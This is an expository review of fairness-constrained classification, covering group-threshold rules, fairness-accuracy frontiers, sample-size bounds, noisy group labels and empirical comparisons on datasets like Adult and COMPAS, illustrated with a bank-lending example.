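According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, the AIF360 software toolkit's version of Agarwal and colleagues' method lets the two groups' acceptance rates differ by up to twice the tolerance the user enters. This is because the method compares each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate. With a tolerance of 0.05, one group can be 0.05 above the overall rate and the other 0.05 below, so a user who wants a gap of at most 0.05 needs to enter 0.025.

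A bank that refuses to decide loans by lottery cannot use these mixtures, so Wei and Niethammer's objection applies in full. The bank can still impose the fairness limit directly on its deterministic classifiers. A limit of 0.15 on unfairness rules out scorecard A, and the bank would then choose B, the more accurate of the other two. The bank can check three scorecards one by one, but searching a large family of models can be very hard, because the lower bounds from duality may no longer reach the true minimum.

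## Later theory: estimation, several groups and other fairness measures

Menon and Williamson left three questions for later work. They gave no guarantee for a classifier estimated from a limited sample. Their sensitive variable takes two values, whereas ethnicity, or a combination of ethnicity and sex, takes more. They also scored yes-or-no decisions, while many lenders rank applicants and lend from the top of the list. The usual score for a ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer ranks above a randomly chosen defaulter. This score averages over pairs of people, so the bank can't consider one applicant at a time, as the derivation of the optimal rule required. Later researchers have worked on the first two questions and added fairness measures, but none of the work described here covers rankings.

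### A stated tolerance instead of a free weight

A bank that uses the combined risk has to try values of λ until the gap between the groups is small enough. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, criticise the 2018 result because its optimal classifiers depend on tuning parameters that are only implicitly linked to the level of unfairness. In the 2024 paper that replaced their 2022 report, Zeng and colleagues start from a tolerance, the largest gap the bank will allow.

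They also allow more fairness measures. A linear disparity measure is an average over all applicants of w × f, where f is the applicant's probability of getting a loan and w is how much a loan to that person adds to the gap. They calculate the gap as group 1's rate minus group 0's. For demographic parity, w is 1/π̄ in group 1 and −1/(1 − π̄) in group 0. If group 1 has 60% of the applicants, these are 1.67 and −2.5, because one more loan changes the smaller group's rate by more. The most accurate rule within the tolerance accepts an applicant when

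η > 1/2 + (t/2) w

for some number t. The proof adapts the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about detecting as many real effects as possible at a fixed rate of false alarms. Let f* be the rule above, and suppose that t is not negative and that f* uses up the tolerance exactly. Let f be any other rule within the tolerance. Since f* is 1 where 2η − 1 − tw is positive and 0 where it is negative, the product (f* − f)(2η − 1 − tw) is never negative. Averaging over applicants gives

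E[(2η − 1)f*] − E[(2η − 1)f] ≥ t × (tolerance − gap under f) ≥ 0

The error of any rule is a constant minus E[(2η − 1)f], so f* has the lowest error. The argument doesn't require finitely many kinds of applicant, so it also covers continuous populations, for which Menon and Williamson found duality more subtle.

For demographic parity, the two thresholds are 1/2 + t/(2π̄) and 1/2 − t/(2(1 − π̄)). With c = 1/2 and c̄ = π̄, Menon and Williamson's are 1/2 + λ(1 − π̄) and 1/2 − λπ̄. Both pairs agree when

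t = 2λπ̄(1 − π̄)

The factor π̄(1 − π̄) converts the sensitive risk into the mean difference, and the 2 appears because the target risk at c = 1/2 is half the error. So t is the price of the gap in units of error. In the population of 1,000 applicants with four repayment chances, t is 0.48λ, and the bank moves to parity at t = 0.04. That move removes a gap of 30 percentage points and adds 1.2 points of error, and 1.2/30 is 0.04. (One corollary in the 2024 paper omits the 2 in the denominators of the thresholds. Anyone who copied it would shift both thresholds twice as far as intended.)

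Zeng and colleagues say that the 2018 result lacks an explicit form. This is fair with respect to the tolerance, since Menon and Williamson prove that a suitable λ exists but do not identify it. But the newer result is only partly explicit, because the bank still has to search for the t closest to zero that meets the tolerance. Searching over λ in the same way would give the same classifier.

The 2024 paper also gives a way to build the thresholds into the training data. Suppose a group's threshold should be 0.55, but the learning algorithm always uses 0.5. The bank can multiply the number of past repayers in that group by 0.45 and the number of past defaulters by 0.55, or by any two numbers in the same ratio. Someone with a true repayment chance of 55% then has a 50% chance in the altered data. But as Elkan objected, changing the mix of examples has little effect on some learning methods.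 The bank also has to retrain its model at every step of the search.

### More than two groups

A bank can treat men and women alike, and two ethnic groups alike, while treating some combinations very differently. Suppose each cell in this table contains the same number of applicants:

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethnic group A | 80% | 40% |
| Ethnic group B | 40% | 80% |

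A bank could approve loans for 60% of men, 60% of women and 60% of each ethnic group. It would then satisfy demographic parity for sex and for ethnicity, but it could still approve women in ethnic group A half as often as men in that group. Yang and colleagues therefore treat each combination of sex and ethnicity as its own group, although their results also cover separate requirements for each variable.

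They give each group its own multiplier, λₘ. For demographic parity their formula simplifies to the following rule, where pₘ is group m's share of all applicants. The bank accepts when

η(x) > c + Σ (λₘ/pₘ) P(group m | x) − Σ λₘ

Suppose each of the four groups in the table makes up a quarter of the applicants, c = 0.5, and the multipliers are 0.02, 0, 0 and −0.02. A bank that knows everyone's group would use thresholds of 0.58, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.42. If the bank has only an applicant's file, and estimates from it that the applicant belongs to the four groups with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the attribute-blind threshold is 0.54. As with two groups, this is the average of the group thresholds weighted by these probabilities.

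With two groups, the formula turns into Menon and Williamson's, with c̄ = π̄ and

λ = λ₁/π̄ − λ₀/(1 − π̄)

Two multipliers have become one. Under demographic parity, one multiplier is always redundant, because if every group but one has the same acceptance rate as the whole population, the last group must have it too. Yang and colleagues choose the multipliers by trying values on a grid, so fixing the redundant one at zero reduces the search. With four multipliers and 20 values for each, this cuts the number of combinations from 160,000 to 8,000. They also mention faster optimisation methods.

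Zeng and colleagues have a rule of the same form for several groups, but only for exact parity. Yang and colleagues' main addition here is to allow a tolerance. As in the AIF360 version of Agarwal and colleagues' method, the tolerance limits the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate. So if two groups make up 60% and 40% of the applicants, a bank that wants their rates to be within 0.10 of each other has to enter a tolerance of 0.06.

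The same choice makes their ratio measure more lenient than the four-fifths rule. Suppose the larger group has an acceptance rate of 60%, the smaller one 45%, and the overall rate is 54%. The four-fifths rule compares the two groups' rates, and 45/60 is 0.75, which fails. Their measure compares the smaller group's rate with the overall rate, and 45/54 is 0.83, which passes. The required ratio also appears in the formula for the optimal classifier, as Menon and Williamson's disparate-impact factor does, so a bank that changes its requirement cannot just adjust the multipliers.

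### Equalised odds and accuracy parity

The combined risk has only one weight, so it cannot impose equalised odds, which covers both repayers and defaulters. Linear measures make the extension easy to write down, with a second correction added to the threshold:

η > 1/2 + (t₁/2) w₁ + (t₂/2) w₂

Here w₁ is a loan's effect on the gap among repayers, and w₂ is its effect on the gap among defaulters. Zeng and colleagues state that if repayment chances are continuously distributed, then for any positive tolerance, some rule with one threshold per group is optimal. Yang and colleagues reach a similar formula for any number of groups, with two multipliers per group.

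The claim about one threshold per group fails for some populations. One counterexample has two groups of equal size. In group 1, half of the applicants are almost certain to repay and half are almost certain to default. In group 0, half have a repayment chance very close to 0.7 and half very close to 0.3. With one threshold per group, the bank can meet a tolerance of 0.05 only by refusing or accepting nearly everyone, and its error is about 44%.

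A lottery does far better. The bank lends to everyone in group 0 whose chance of repaying is near 0.7, which accepts 70% of that group's repayers and 30% of its defaulters. In group 1 it lends to a random 75% of the near-certain repayers and a random 25% of the near-certain defaulters. Both gaps are 0.05 and the error is 27.5%. Every applicant in group 1 has a score of zero under the corresponding t₁ and t₂, which are just outside the range the theorem allows. This agrees with Hardt and colleagues' earlier finding that equalised odds may require randomisation even when scores are continuous. The policy is unattractive, however, because the bank knowingly lends to people who will default and refuses people who will repay.

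Accuracy parity, which requires the same error rate in every group, has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues believe they are the first to derive the optimal classifier for it, though the 2022 report by Zeng and colleagues already covers the same condition under the name of overall accuracy equality. When the bank knows each applicant's group and c = 1/2, their score for someone in group m is

(η − 1/2)(1 + 2k), where k = λₘ/pₘ − Σ λⱼ

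If the second bracket is positive, the threshold remains 1/2 and no decision changes. If it is negative, the bank reverses every decision in the group. If it is zero, everyone in the group is tied and the formula does not determine the decisions.

The population with four repayment chances shows why. Without a fairness requirement, the bank misclassifies 33% of group 1 and 35.5% of group 0. It cannot lower group 0's error rate, because a threshold of 1/2 already gives the fewest possible errors. To reach exact parity, it has to make 15 more mistakes in group 1. Any 15 would satisfy the requirement, and none would benefit anyone in group 0. The requirement makes more sense for an attribute-blind bank, which uses one rule for everybody and may be able to shift errors from one group to the other.

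### A separate cost for each training example

A bank that wants a linear scorecard instead of the plug-in method's curved boundary needs to account for fairness during training. Yang and colleagues do this with costs that differ between applicants. Let Q(x) be the fairness correction to the threshold, so that the optimal rule accepts when η(x) is above c + Q(x). During training, a false positive for an applicant with file x then costs c + Q(x), and a false negative costs 1 − c − Q(x). By Elkan's argument, the rule with the lowest expected cost has the threshold c + Q(x) for every file x.

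With two groups, these costs are averages of the previous section's training weights, which depended on each past applicant's recorded group. At c = 0.5, c̄ = 0.6 and λ = 0.5, a past applicant who repaid had a weight of 0.3 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 0. If the applicant has an estimated 70% chance of belonging to group 1, based on their file, the average weight is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45. The new method gives the same result, since Q is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.05 and 1 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. Averaging removes the random variation in group membership from the training weights but introduces any error in the estimated probabilities.

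The guarantee of optimality holds only when training searches over all possible classifiers. If the bank restricts itself to scorecards, it gets the one with the lowest total cost, which may not be the most accurate scorecard at its level of fairness. Each new set of multipliers also requires retraining. Yang and colleagues suggest first using the plug-in method to find promising multipliers, since that takes only arithmetic.

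### How much data the frontier needs

Sharma and colleagues estimate the frontier without training a classifier. Their data pair each person's probability of Y = 1 with that person's group, so an auditor could estimate how accurate a fair lender could be without seeing anyone's file. Sharma and colleagues split the sample in two. They use the first part to estimate the size of each group, from which they compute the thresholds for a chosen t. They use the second part to estimate the error and the gap that those thresholds produce.

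They prove how large the first part must be for the thresholds to be accurate to within ε. The required size grows with t² and with 1/ε². The 1/ε² factor is usual in statistics, where halving the error takes four times the data. The t² factor arises because the threshold is 1/2 ± t/(2p), where p is the group's share, so a larger t magnifies the effect of any error in estimating p. At t = 0, the threshold is 1/2 regardless of p, so p doesn't need to be estimated.

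Small groups are costly because p is in the denominator. If the auditor's estimate of a share is off by 0.01, the correction is wrong by about 2.5% for a group with 40% of the people and by about 25% for a group with 4%. For demographic parity and 95% confidence, the main term of their bound is

2.19 t²/(ε²p⁴)

With t = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is about 2,140 people when p is 0.4 and 21 million when p is 0.04.

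The second figure exaggerates the difficulty. At t = 0.05, the small group's threshold would move by 0.625, which puts it outside the range from 0 to 1. A t of 0.005 is enough to move it by 0.0625, as in the larger group, and the bound then falls to 214,000. Part of the difficulty also comes from the choice of scale. Menon and Williamson's thresholds, 1/2 + λ(1 − π̄) and 1/2 − λπ̄, don't divide by a share, so an error of 0.01 in the estimate of π̄ moves them by 0.01λ. An auditor who wants the whole curve could avoid most of the problem by stepping through values of λ instead of t.

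Any choice of scale still requires estimating the small group's acceptance rate. In a sample of 1,000, a group with a 4% share has 40 members. If about half of them get loans, the estimated rate has a standard error of 8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for a group of 400.

The bounds are also conservative. To estimate the error rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, Sharma and colleagues require about 860,000 people in the second part of the sample. An ordinary standard-error calculation gives at most about 20,000 in each part when the thresholds are near 0.5.

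Two limits matter more in practice. The guarantees apply to a value of t fixed in advance, whereas the bisection search chooses each value after looking at the data. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a fixed grid as one remedy. Covering 50 grid points at once needs less than twice as much data as covering one, because the data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. The guarantees also assume that the probabilities are the true ones. If a model assigns chances of 0.9 and 0.1 to people whose real chances are 0.7 and 0.3, the estimated error without any fairness requirement is 10%, but the lowest possible error is 30%, so an auditor who used those scores would set a standard that no lender could meet.

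*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* studies guarantees for a trained classifier, which is a separate problem from estimating the frontier. It also studies what is lost when the classifier does not use group membership.

### Unreliable group records

All of these methods require data on which group people belong to, at least in the training data. People may hide their group, for example if they fear discrimination. The correction by Lamy and colleagues changes only the tolerance, and it depends on how often each group's records are wrong. The bank can estimate these error rates with methods researchers had already developed for unreliable labels.

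The correction increases sampling error. In the earlier example, the recorded gap was 0.7 times the true gap. Dividing it by 0.7 also divides its sampling error by 0.7, so the bank needs about twice as many applicants for the same precision. The correction is also sensitive to the estimated error rates. If the true factor is 0.5, a bank that assumes 0.7 and keeps the recorded gap to 0.07 will calculate a true gap of 0.10 when it is actually 0.14.

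A conference reviewer of the paper by Lamy and colleagues objected that the result covers only two groups, and only demographic parity and its version for people with Y = 1. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) presents a method that allows more than two groups and has high-probability guarantees for both accuracy and fairness. The method also handles the false discovery rate, which for a bank is the share of accepted applicants who default. Because this rate has the number of accepted applicants in its denominator, the gap between two groups' rates is not a linear disparity measure, and a single multiplier on a linear measure would not control it.

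### A convex alternative from the same authors

In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) require the groups' average losses to be commensurate, meaning similar in size, instead of subtracting one risk from another. They measure this similarity with tools that mathematical finance uses to compare risky investments. They object that several earlier definitions of fairness either need exactly two groups or lead to non-convex training problems. Their own earlier combined risk has the first limitation, and with logistic losses it can have the second when λ is large.

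Their main example is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) explains it as the worst average loss over subgroups of a given size. Suppose three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the applicants and have average losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The overall average is 0.29. The CVaR for the worst-off half is the average over the second and third groups, (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.38. A smaller share puts more weight on the third group, and at 20% the CVaR equals that group's loss of 0.5.

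CVaR is convex and never falls when a group's loss rises, so combining it with a convex loss, such as the logistic loss of a linear model, gives a convex training problem at every setting. CVaR works for any number of groups, and the general definition also allows sensitive variables with continuous values, such as age. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) credits the 2019 paper with another reason to want convexity. If a measure of unfairness isn't convex, dividing the groups into subgroups can lower it, so a bank could appear fairer just by recording finer categories.

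Other measures from finance can replace CVaR. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) considers, among others, the average loss plus a penalty for losses above the average. For the three groups, the average loss is 0.29 and the average excess is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.045, so with a penalty weight of 1 the total is 0.335.

However, this approach no longer controls who gets loans. In the population with four repayment chances, the most accurate rule has nearly equal error rates in the two groups (33% and 35.5%) but unequal acceptance rates (60% and 30%). Moving to demographic parity adds 12 mistakes, all in group 0, and raises that group's error rate to 38.5%. A bank that minimised CVaR would therefore reject this change, which the combined risk favours.

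If the bank may use group membership and any decision rule, CVaR doesn't change its decisions, and both groups keep the threshold c. The bank can minimise each group's loss separately, and since CVaR never falls when a loss rises, doing so also minimises CVaR. Unlike accuracy parity, CVaR therefore never gives the bank a reason to make deliberate mistakes in the better-off group. It affects decisions only when the groups have to share a model that cannot serve all of them equally well.

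## Tests on data

A rule that is optimal when the class-probabilities are known may do worse than a cruder one when a bank has to estimate them from a few thousand records.

### Menon and Williamson's own tests

Menon and Williamson ran three tests for their 2017 preprint and reported the results only as plots. Two used the German credit data, which cover 1,000 loan applicants. The sensitive variable in those two was whether the applicant was over 25.

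One test checked the link between the disparate-impact factor and the balanced cost-sensitive risk. Menon and Williamson set the required factor τ at 0.8 and trained logistic models to predict each applicant's age group, with a false-positive cost of 0.556. To get both accurate and inaccurate models, they flipped varying shares of the age labels in the training data but left the test data unchanged. For every model, the factor on the test data was above 0.8 exactly when the risk was above 0.444.

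The equivalence is algebraic and holds for any two acceptance rates, including those in a test sample, so no dataset could have given a different result. The test could have exposed a programming mistake, but it isn't evidence that the method works.

On the same data, Menon and Williamson compared the plug-in method with Zafar and colleagues' covariance method. They fitted one logistic regression to the credit outcome and another to the age group, combined them and varied λ. For the covariance method, they varied the limit on the covariance. They plotted the balanced error for the credit outcome against the symmetrised mean difference. The plug-in method was generally competitive and had lower error at the fairest settings. But a 2:1 split leaves only about 333 people for testing. Even if these people formed two equal groups, the difference between two acceptance rates near 50% would have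 a standard error of 5.5 percentage points in any one split, so a slightly lower curve is only weak evidence that the plug-in method is better.

The third test used 10,000 artificial points with two features, following a design by Zafar and colleagues. Half the points had Y = 1, and each class followed its own Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A point's group probability was the probability that the point, rotated by 0.5 radians, would have Y = 1, so the target and sensitive variables were closely related. The two methods' curves nearly coincided, but the plug-in method did slightly worse at high levels of fairness. Menon and Williamson suspected that logistic regression was the wrong model for these data. When they gave both methods quadratic features (squares and products of the original two), the plug-in method did slightly better than the other method.

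The true boundary is curved because the two classes have different spreads. The reason they give, that each class spreads unevenly in different directions, isn't quite right, because the boundary would be a straight line if both classes had the same uneven spread. For a point whose second feature is 0, the true chance of Y = 1 is 55% when the first feature is 0, 77% when it is 5 and 71% when it is 7. A logistic regression on the original features can only produce a chance that keeps rising or keeps falling as the first feature increases, so it will be wrong somewhere however much data it gets.

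Errors like this probably do more harm as λ grows. At λ = 0, the estimate of η only has to be on the correct side of c. At larger λ, the decision depends on how η − c compares with λ(η̄ − c̄), so the sizes of both estimates matter. The covariance method doesn't need correct probabilities, because it searches directly for a good straight boundary within its covariance limit.

### Group thresholds on large datasets

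When the bank may use the applicant's group, the plug-in method is an ordinary risk score with a separate threshold for each group. Researchers have proposed many methods more elaborate than this, believing that thresholds added after training must reduce accuracy. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested this belief on 11,000 models in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*.

Their main data come from the 2018 American Community Survey. The five tasks are to predict income, commuting time, health insurance coverage, change of address and employment, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records. Race is the sensitive variable, divided first into four groups and then into two. With a smaller medical survey, this makes 11 scenarios. In each scenario they trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods, including Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method and plain models with no fairness requirement. They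 measured violations of equalised odds by the larger of the gaps between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates.

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons often put thresholds at a disadvantage. Researchers usually set the thresholds to give exact equality but allowed the rival method a small gap. The methods also started from different models. Suppose a fairness method built on boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, has 80% accuracy at a gap of 0.05, while thresholds on a logistic regression have 78% at the same gap. The two extra points may come entirely from the trees, not the fairness method.

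The remedy, "unprocessing", is to take the risk scores of the fairness-trained model and choose group thresholds that maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. This recovers the unconstrained model underlying the constrained one. One can then pick the most accurate unprocessed model and set new thresholds on its scores for any desired fairness gap.

On every dataset, thresholds on that single model matched or beat all 1,000 trained models at every level of the gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The comparison favored the rival methods, because Cruz and Hardt chose their one model on separate validation data without looking at fairness, whereas each rival method had 50 attempts to do well on the test data. The thresholds also took little computation, while Agarwal and colleagues' main method took about ten times as long to train as the boosted trees it used.

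On three of the five survey tasks, however, the most accurate underlying scores came from boosted trees combined with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing time may be one reason. A bank could train such a model for its better scores and still use thresholds to set the level of fairness.

Cruz and Hardt did not test demographic parity, although Menon and Williamson's theory gives the same reason to expect thresholds to do well there. The study's results also don't help an attribute-blind bank, which cannot apply a different threshold to each group. Cruz and Hardt used only tabular data, where boosted trees probably come close to the true probabilities, and left images and text to later work.

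### Smaller datasets and images

Later studies found more room for improvement in the cases that Cruz and Hardt did not cover. Yang and colleagues tested the after-training and training-time versions of their method on Adult, a set of 48,842 American census records with income above $50,000 as the target, and on COMPAS, which contains records of 5,278 defendants, including whether they reoffended. They tried multipliers between −1 and 1. Much of that range is useless for demographic parity, since with two equal groups, multipliers of 1 and −1 would put the group thresholds 4 apart.

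The results are mostly curves. In most cases, both versions had better trade-offs than Agarwal and colleagues' method and a competing after-training method, especially when the classifier could not use group membership. The training-time version often did better than the after-training version, and its advantage was clearer on COMPAS. In theory both lead to the same classifier, so the difference must come from estimation. Yang and colleagues kept half of each dataset for testing and a quarter for tuning, which left only about 1,320 COMPAS records for fitting the models.

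Menon and Williamson give numbers for one result, on the Adult dataset. The unconstrained classifier had an accuracy of 0.872 and an unfairness of 0.058, measured by false-positive rates. Their methods reduced the unfairness to below 0.01 and lowered the accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, to about 0.861. This comparison did not include any rival methods.

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, tried to keep the convenience of thresholds while improving the scores they are applied to. Their method trains a network to reshape the input features so that borderline scores lie close to the thresholds for exact parity. The user can then choose any tolerance without retraining. They compared it with Zeng and colleagues' plain group thresholds and with EPO and FairBiNN, two methods that train a new model for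 every setting.

Their main score is the area between a method's trade-off curve and a reference point with low accuracy and a large gap in acceptance rates, so a higher score is better. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Dataset | Plain thresholds | Reshaped features and thresholds | EPO | FairBiNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.726 ± 0.026 | 0.820 ± 0.005 | 0.773 ± 0.060 | 0.692 ± 0.045 |
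| UTKFace (faces) | 0.820 ± 0.020 | 0.858 ± 0.025 | 0.846 ± 0.024 | 0.888 ± 0.024 |
| Adult | 0.785 ± 0.041 | 0.801 ± 0.038 | 0.724 ± 0.072 | 0.755 ± 0.055 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 ± 0.084 | 0.816 ± 0.038 | 0.819 ± 0.060 | 0.841 ± 0.074 |

Reshaping the features clearly helped on CelebA, but on Adult and COMPAS the improvement over plain thresholds is smaller than the variation between runs. This fits Cruz and Hardt's explanation. No method could beat group thresholds on demographic parity if the thresholds were applied to the true probabilities, so any real improvement means that the original network's probabilities were inaccurate. Such inaccuracy is more likely with images than with tabular data.

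The area can be high even when several settings are poor, because one excellent point can make up for them. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore also measured how much of the curve lies far from the ideal corner, so lower scores are better. Their method scored best on all four datasets, and plain thresholds came second. On Adult the two were almost level, at 0.251 and 0.253, while FairBiNN scored 0.351 and EPO 0.480.

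These comparisons don't measure how far the best method is from the best possible one. Sharma and colleagues estimated that limit on three kinds of data. They calculated the true probabilities for artificial Gaussian data, used the share of people who chose each label for CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs labelled by many people, and used the predictions of a logistic regression for Adult. Averaged over five runs, their estimated limit had lower error than Agarwal and colleagues' method and two newer ones, OxonFair and Fairret, at the same level of unfairness. A fourth method, MIFPO, often had lower error than the estimated limit for demographic parity, but it optimises its own lower bound rather than the true trade-off. The main text gives these results only as curves.

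Some of the rival methods also had more error than the estimated limit even with no fairness requirement. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these methods may be overfitting. Whatever the cause, fairness does not account for that part of the gap, and attributing it to fairness would repeat the mistake that unprocessing corrects. The Gaussian result is the most convincing of the three. On Adult, the supposed limit depends on a logistic regression, the same kind of model that failed in Menon and Williamson's artificial test.

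### Public-policy projects

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes that can help only a fixed number of people. Three were projects with government agencies:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of being booked into jail.
- San Jose, California, could not inspect all 4,500 of its multi-unit properties every year and wanted to find those with serious safety violations.
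- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in San Salvador most likely to drop out.

The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, an American crowdfunding charity for schools, to pick 1,000 funding requests at risk of failing.

Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that had the predicted outcome. They measured fairness by equality of opportunity, comparing the share of people in need whom the programme would reach in each group. They set a threshold for each group on data from one period and tested the thresholds on data from a later one, as an agency would have to do.

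Without a correction, the Kansas models reached white people in need at a rate 40% to 100% higher than Black people in need. Group thresholds brought the ratio of the two rates close to 1. In all four projects, precision changed by no more than one percentage point, with p-values between 0.47 and 0.84. High p-values alone are weak evidence that precision was unaffected, because a study with few time periods can easily miss a real loss, so the size of the change is more informative. On the Kansas list, one percentage point is five people out of 500. In a first experiment there, covering many models in one period, the average loss was 0.06 points, or less than one person.

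Rodolfa and colleagues note that Menon and Williamson's method is equivalent to group thresholds under certain conditions, so these results are also relevant to the combined risk. They also tried choosing the best model for each group separately, but this more complex approach was no better than thresholds on a single model.

### When the number of positive decisions is fixed

On the fairness frontier, a bank can make more or fewer loans to become fairer. A programme with 500 places cannot do this, since every extra place for one group has to come from another. The table uses the population with four repayment chances to show how much the number of places matters. It compares lending to the applicants with the highest chances of repayment with lending at equal rates to both groups, for the same number of loans.

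| Loans | Expected to repay, highest chances | Expected to repay, equal rates | Loss of precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 220 | 176 | 166.4 | 4.4 points |
| 300 | 224 | 224 | 0 |
| 480 | 332 | 321.2 | 2.3 points |
| 600 | 386 | 386 | 0 |

At 100, 300 and 600 loans, the bank can reach parity without lending to applicants who are less likely to repay, because many applicants are tied for the last places and enough of them are in group 0. At 220 loans, the bank has just enough money for everyone with an 80% chance of repaying, so there are no ties to choose among. To reach parity, it must replace 48 of these applicants, all from group 1, with people in group 0 who have a 60% chance.

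Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, measured this effect on six datasets. At every acceptance rate from 1% to 100%, they compared the usual ranking with one that gives both groups equal acceptance rates or equal true-positive rates. The table shows the average loss of precision across these rates. The base-rate gap is the difference between the groups' shares of people with Y = 1.

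| Dataset | Base-rate gap | Loss under demographic parity | Loss under equality of opportunity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 19.5 points | 2.4 points | 1.0 |
| COMPAS | 24.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Dutch census | 29.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Law school | 19.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| CelebA | 29.8 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin images) | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The losses vary widely around these averages, which Goethals and colleagues show only as curves. On Adult, COMPAS and both image datasets, the loss was greatest when few people could get a positive decision. On the Dutch data it was greatest at medium acceptance rates, and on the law school data at high ones. These results agree only partly with those of Rodolfa and colleagues. Goethals and colleagues found negligible losses for very short lists only when the model was good and the outcome was much more common than the available places. When the outcome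 was rare, short lists usually led to large losses. Still, the average losses under equality of opportunity, the standard that Rodolfa and colleagues used, are all 1.3 points or less.

Goethals and colleagues also altered the Adult data one property at a time. Shrinking the base-rate gap or the protected group reduced the accuracy lost to fairness. Adding random noise to everyone's features also reduced it, because a model that can hardly distinguish between people has little accuracy to lose. A small loss can therefore be a sign of a bad model. Adding noise to only the protected group's features increased the loss, especially under equality of opportunity.

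They state that with a perfect model, the largest loss would equal the base-rate gap, but this is not always true. For example, a bank might make 500 loans across two groups of 500 people, one with 300 future repayers and the other with 200. A perfect model would pick only repayers. If each group had to receive 250 loans, 50 would go to defaulters, so precision would fall by 10 percentage points, half the base-rate gap of 20 points.

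Goethals and colleagues also argue that earlier work, including Menon and Williamson's, overestimates the cost of fairness when resources are limited. This may hold for a bank that can make far fewer loans than it wants to. It fails when the number of loans is fixed at what the bank would have chosen anyway, because fixing the number can then only raise the cost. In the population with four repayment chances, the bank would choose to make 480 loans. If it may expand to 600, parity adds 12 mistakes. If it must stay at 480, parity adds 21.6, because each time a defaulter takes a repayer's place, the bank makes two mistakes, refusing the repayer and lending to the defaulter.

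### Old data, small samples and recorded labels

Cruz and Hardt avoided two of the field's most popular datasets, German credit and COMPAS. The German credit records date from 1973–1975, and their coding makes it impossible to recover a person's sex. COMPAS has measurement biases, and some of its features leak information about the outcome. Yet Yang and colleagues, Goethals and colleagues, and Sakata and Fukuchi all used COMPAS. Their results show how methods compare on those records, but are a poor guide to how much accuracy a court would lose today by making its predictions fairer.

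Small test sets make the fairness measure noisy. Yang and colleagues tested on about 2,640 COMPAS records, of which roughly 60% belong to African-American defendants. If both groups' acceptance rates are near 50%, the difference between them has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so a measured gap of 1 point is compatible with a true gap of 0 or 4 points. In Cruz and Hardt's income task, with about 320,000 test records, the standard error would be 0.2 points for two groups of equal size. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable than the individual figures, because all methods are tested on the same records. But if a researcher tries many settings and plots the best results on the test data, every curve will look better than it would on new people, especially when the test set is small.

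A larger sample doesn't help if the recorded outcome is the wrong one. In the Kansas project, the label was a jail booking, not a need for mental health care. In Goethals and colleagues' CelebA test, the label was whether a celebrity wore earrings, so that test's loss, the largest in their table, has no bearing on any decision about a person's life. They also point out that banks know much less about how refused applicants would have repaid than about their own borrowers. All these experiments measure accuracy against the recorded labels, so a correction that brought decisions closer to the truth but further from a biased record would appear as a loss of accuracy.

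## Objections from welfare, law and biased labels

Moving to parity in the population with four repayment chances added 12 mistakes, according to the bank's records. If those records are wrong in a way that disadvantages group 0, the true figure is smaller, and parity may reduce mistakes. This objection applies to all research that weighs accuracy against fairness. The objections about welfare, proxies and law apply more directly to Menon and Williamson's formula.

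### When the records understate one group

Suppose the bank's staff recorded some of group 0's repaid loans as defaults, perhaps because they had less patience with that group's late payments. If they did this to a share ν of the group's repayers, at the same rate whatever else was in their files, each recorded chance of repayment in the group is 1 − ν times the true one. The 120 people in group 0 who gain loans at parity have a recorded chance of 0.45, so their true chance is 0.45/(1 − ν).

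| Group 0's repayers on file as defaulters | True chance for the 120 | Change in true mistakes at parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.45 | +12 |
| 5% | 0.474 | +6.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.5625 | −15 |

At 20%, the trade-off disappears. Group 0's true repayment rate is then 56.9%, almost the same as group 1's 57%. A bank that knew the true outcomes and cared only about accuracy would lend to 60% of each group. Moving to parity lowers the true error from 34.55% to 33.05%, but the error measured from the bank's records rises from 34.0% to 35.2%.

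Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object that researchers across the field cite biased data as the reason for needing fairness methods, then measure accuracy against the same data. If the labels contain past unfairness, they argue, the supposed trade-off is tautological because it sets fairness against unfairness.

The strength of this argument depends on what the label records. Their main example is redlining, the American practice of denying loans to qualified Black applicants, and they describe the data as marking those applicants as defaulters. That description is right if the label is the bank's past decision. If the label is repayment, a refused applicant has no label, so redlining leaves people out of the data instead of mislabelling them.

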